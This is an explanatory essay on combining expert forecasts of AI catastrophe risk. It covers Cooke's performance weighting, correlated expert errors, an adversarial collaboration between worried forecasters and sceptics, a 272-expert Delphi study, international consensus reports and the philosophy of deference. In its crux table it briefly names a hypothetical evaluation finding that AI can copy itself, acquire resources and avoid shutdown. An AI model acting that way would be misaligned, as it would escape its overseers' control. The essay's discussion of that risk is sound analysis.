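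The evidence that performance weights improve the combined answer is good, but weaker than it first looked. They beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early comparisons, but as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the researchers had tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. Eggstaff and colleagues later set the weights on some questions and tested them on the others. Performance weights still helped across 62 studies, according to Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*.

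*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed forecasts by 530 experts on 580 questions. Combining the experts' full ranges and taking the median improved on the usual shortcut of averaging their best guesses by 65% when experts were weighted by performance, and by 46% when they were weighted equally. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, rather than from weighting them by performance. Another reason to distrust averages of best guesses is that very large errors seem to be so common that the average may never stabilise, however many experts are added (Cooke, 2026, *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*).

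Weighting experts' opinions is most useful when some of the experts are bad. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used language models as the experts. Equal averaging worked well when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added. The seed questions could identify the unreliable models.

The small number of seed questions is a weakness of Cooke's Classical Model. Bolger and Rowe thought that ten were too few, and calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The problem is worse for AI, because scores on different tests tend to rise together, so questions about them are not independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence. Even with a correction, questions about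 next year's scores do not test judgement about extinction. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to estimates of long-range risk.

### How far the answer depends on assumptions

Without test results, the outsider can still adjust for the mistakes that colleagues share. By the formula for the effective number of experts, 40 lab researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 count as about 2.4 independent experts, and 400 academics with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 5. The academics therefore get only about twice the weight of the lab researchers, despite being ten times as numerous, and the weighted average of the two opinions is about 33%.

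Nobody has measured these correlations, and other values are easy to defend.

| Assumption | Lab researchers' share of the weight | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| All errors independent (headcount) | 9% | 24% |
| Correlation 0.4 among lab researchers, 0.2 among academics | 33% | 33% |
| 0.2 in both groups | 48% | 39% |
| 0.2 among lab researchers, 0.4 among academics | 65% | 46% |
| 0.1 among lab researchers, 0.5 among academics | 80% | 52% |
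| 0.4 and 0.2, plus 0.1 between the groups | 24% | 30% |
| 0.4 and 0.2, with half the error variance for each lab researcher | 49% | 40% |
| 0.4 and 0.2, after taking 20 points off the lab figure | 33% | 27% |
| 0.4 and 0.2, after adding 10 points to the academic figure | 33% | 40% |

An outsider might choose a correlation of 0.4 for lab researchers because they see the same unpublished results and have similar financial interests. But she might instead argue that academics all rely on the same published benchmarks, while staff at rival labs run different tests. Swapping the two correlations raises the answer from 33% to 46%.

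If the two groups also share some mistakes with each other, the academics gain weight. Let *A* and *B* be the error variances of the lab and academic averages, and *C* the covariance between them. The lab weight that makes the combined error smallest is:

Lab weight = (*B* − *C*) / (*A* + *B* − 2*C*)

If the variance of a single expert's errors is set to 1, the error variance is 0.415 for the lab researchers' average (*A*) and 0.202 for the academics' average (*B*). If the errors of experts in different groups have a correlation of 0.1, the covariance between the two averages (*C*) is 0.1, and the lab researchers' weight falls from 33% to 24%. At a correlation of 0.2, they would get almost no weight, because their average would repeat the academics' errors and add more of its own.

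The outsider should make a separate adjustment for bias only if she knows its direction. If she thinks that selective hiring and share ownership have raised the lab figure by 20 points, she should subtract those points before averaging. She may also think that the academics' figure is 10 points too low because they haven't seen the newest models. Making both corrections gives 33% again, which shows how easily someone could choose corrections to reach a figure she already liked. If she suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction, she shouldn't apply a further discount, because the correlation already covers shared errors of this kind and she would be counting the bias twice.

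The calculation is still useful because it shows why people disagree over the final figure. They disagree about how much the lab researchers know that academics don't, and about how much colleagues repeat one another. Surveying another thousand academics would do little to settle either question.

### When an average hides the finding

No expert in the example believes the 33% figure. If half the field expected a dam to hold and the other half expected it to burst, an engineer who reported a moderate risk would leave out the most important fact, which is that the experts disagree. When opinions cluster around two estimates, readers need to know both estimates and how many experts are near each.

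CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. It compares the problem to a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and giving a single figure would imply knowledge that nobody has. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* cites philosophers who likewise prefer a set of probabilities, because averaging can overstate precision when experts disagree. An outsider who took this advice would report a range such as 20–60%, which is honest but won't help someone whose decision depends on whether the chance is above 40%.

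Averaging makes even less sense when experts have answered different questions. In a pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. When both groups were told to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, their medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would reach that point.

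The experts and superforecasters did not converge on what faster progress would do. The experts gave a median probability of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%. Their written reasons help explain the difference, since most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The groups were small, but averaging their answers would combine forecasts about two different scenarios.

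Experts who appear to disagree in public debates sometimes hold compatible views. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. It then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and checked whether one person could hold both. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, 37% of those on jobs and 26% of those on human relationships, so most of the apparent opponents on the last two subjects could both have been right. The guests who did disagree about existential risk mostly differed over causes and forecasts rather than values or present facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover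 from a failure.

### Twenty-two forecasters try to settle it

One alternative to averaging is to have the two sides work out exactly where they differ. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and held video calls in which members of opposite camps summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median worried participant spent 31.

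The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, so even this small movement was partly a response to outside events.

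Each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they failed to agree. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants argued that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct.

The organisers also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. They scored each question by how likely the event was and how far it would move a person's estimate.

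| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Whom it would move | Chance they gave it | Estimate of catastrophe if yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates? | Worried group | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | Worried group | 25% | 25% | 23% |
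| The same question | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

(These are separate medians, so the figures in a row need not fit together exactly.)

Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants probably expected people whose reasoning they trusted to move only if important new evidence had appeared. The organisers don't think participants planned to copy their friends. But the median sceptic would not have moved at all if the alignment researchers had changed their minds, so even a dramatic shift among the specialists might not end the argument.

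The question about METR's findings did the most to bring the two sides together, but learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions on other popular subjects of debate, such as whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030, had no value for the median member of either group.

One of the questions may already have an answer. Participants estimated the chance that AI would by 2030 solve a Millennium Prize problem or one of a few other famous problems in mathematics. The median sceptic said 20% and the median worried participant said 10%. If OpenAI's apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, the answer is yes. But the sceptics had said that a yes would leave their estimate of the chance of catastrophe at about 0.12%, and the worried group had said it would leave theirs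 at about 20%. By the participants' own account, then, a result that most of them thought unlikely would be almost no evidence about which side is right on catastrophe.

These conditional answers varied with the time spent on them. When the worried group considered what they would think if AI caused two increasingly deadly disasters by 2030, their median estimate of catastrophe was 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour. The organisers had also chosen people for their disagreement, partly on the advice of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% can't be used to estimate how many practitioners hold either view.

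Over longer periods the two sides were much closer. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. For the next thousand years, the worried group gave a median 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or a halving of the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. Averaging the two sides' estimates of the risk by 2100 would have hidden this similarity.

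The lack of movement may be partly specific to AI risk. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents on other questions whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, but nobody can run one now to settle a disagreement about the year 2100.

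### A Delphi study of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most famous participant. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years.

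The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. With practical and affordable countermeasures, that estimate fell to 12%, and none of the 24 estimates fell below 5%.

These percentages are far higher than most estimates of extinction, largely because "catastrophic" covered much more, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and severe damage to democracy. It would also be wrong to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent. Eighteen independent 10% risks would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated and that they did not ask for a joint probability.

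In the study, the experts often agreed that users and the public were highly vulnerable to AI's risks, and that the developers of general-purpose AI and governments bore most of the responsibility for dealing with them. The researchers counted the experts as agreeing on a rating only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.

The researchers set no such standard for the probabilities of catastrophe, on which the experts still differed sharply after three rounds. The published figures are means, and a mean of about 21% could come from everyone saying 21%, or from two-thirds saying 2% and a third saying 60%. A reader who sees "272 experts" beside a percentage may mistake it for the result of a consensus process.

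The panel included policy advisers and governance specialists, so it was not a sample of practitioners either. Some experts had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Experts rated only risks within their own expertise, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists who volunteer to assess a danger may be unusually worried about it. The study's most reliable result is probably its account of what such specialists think governments and developers should be responsible for.

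### Official consensus reports

Governments have tried to get a common answer by appointing experts to write one. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, while a separate team of researchers wrote the report and had the final say over the text. At the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

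The advisers held very different views. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, fears extinction, while Arvind Narayanan considers AI a normal technology. The report described such differences. It said that some experts found it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some found it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is fairer than a forced compromise, but the report did not say how many experts held each view. It also said that it did not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so an outsider shouldn't assume that everyone listed endorsed it.

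The United Nations General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Anyone could apply. The Secretary-General chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Members serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly report that summarises the evidence without recommending policies. The panel doesn't cover military uses of AI.

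The rules on nationality make the panel more representative of the world's countries, but not necessarily of practitioners, who are heavily concentrated in a few of them. The United States voted against the appointments and called the panel an overreach of the United Nations' mandate. In 2024 Hadrien Pouget and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions had pointed to a tension between political legitimacy and scientific quality in such reports. They suggested that the United Nations focus on involving every country while an independent group of scientists studied the risks in depth.

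But the two bodies overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and is also a member of the United Nations panel, and both bodies rely on much of the same published research. If they reach the same conclusion, that will be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviews.

The word "consensus" in a title is weak evidence that experts agree. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from government agencies, universities, companies and safety groups, including the Future of Life Institute. To judge how much agreement there was, an outsider would also need to know who was invited and what happened to objections.

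Consensus reports can also leave out what experts can't agree on, even when it matters most. In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the IPCC for excluding faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica from its headline projections of sea-level rise. The IPCC had left it out because scientists did not understand it well enough, but readers could easily underestimate the worst case as a result. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall later used Cooke's method to get estimates from ice-sheet specialists. The results were very uncertain, but policymakers could at least see the range. The International AI Safety Report avoids the IPCC's mistake by discussing loss of control at length, but it gives no probability or count of opinions, so a minister still can't tell how widely experts share the worry.

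### Should outsiders defer?

Philosophers disagree about whether non-experts should adopt the experts' view, suspend judgement or weigh the arguments themselves. Linda Zagzebski makes a strong case for deferring. She argues that when outsiders have good reason to think an authority is more likely to be right than they are, the authority's opinion should replace their own reasons and not just be added to them, since adding them would dilute a better judgement with a worse one. Jennifer Lackey replies that people who have set aside all their own reasons would have no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous.

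Deferring to experts is also harder when they disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs, and who all know one another's current estimates, must end up agreeing. This suggests that experts who remain far apart are being stubborn or started from different assumptions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice. The 22 forecasters plainly started with different beliefs.

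Bertrand Russell wrote in 1928 that when experts disagree, a non-expert can't regard any opinion as certain. He did not say that all opinions are then equally good, and a range of 20–60% still rules out both near-certainty and near-impossibility. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* distinguishes topics on which experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which they don't. Suspending judgement makes most sense on the second kind, which may include extinction. But a minister who suspends judgement still has to approve or reject a safety law. She can sometimes do so without choosing between 20% and 60%, for example if the law would be worth passing at any risk above 10%.

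People who worry about AI have argued over deference themselves. In 2017 Gregory Lewis, a doctor and researcher, published a defence of "epistemic modesty", according to which people should usually adopt the balance of informed opinion even when their own reasoning points elsewhere. A few weeks later Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Inadequate Equilibria* that institutions often reward experts for something other than being right, so a careful outsider can sometimes do better. The researchers who persisted with neural networks in the 2000s would have given up if they had followed Lewis's rule in their work. (Lewis could answer that they were free to keep working on the idea while admitting that most experts doubted it.)

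Michael Huemer argues that thinking for oneself is often the worst of the three policies for a layperson, because she is likely to know less than the experts and to favour conclusions she already likes. A simple calculation supports him on most questions. Suppose that the experts' shared view is right 70% of the time, that an outsider who studies the arguments is right 55% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If she disagrees with the experts, the chance that they are right falls only to about 66%, so she has reason to be slightly less sure of their view but not to reject it.

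When the experts are evenly split, even an outsider who is right 55% of the time has some reason to favor the side she finds more convincing, though she should be only 55% confident in it. She may do better on narrower questions that require little technical knowledge. For example, she may be unable to judge a claim about neural networks but still notice that the lab researchers who said 60% were picturing well-defined programming projects, while the academics who said 20% were picturing original discoveries. Both groups could then be right, and she would do better to ask them again than to average their answers.
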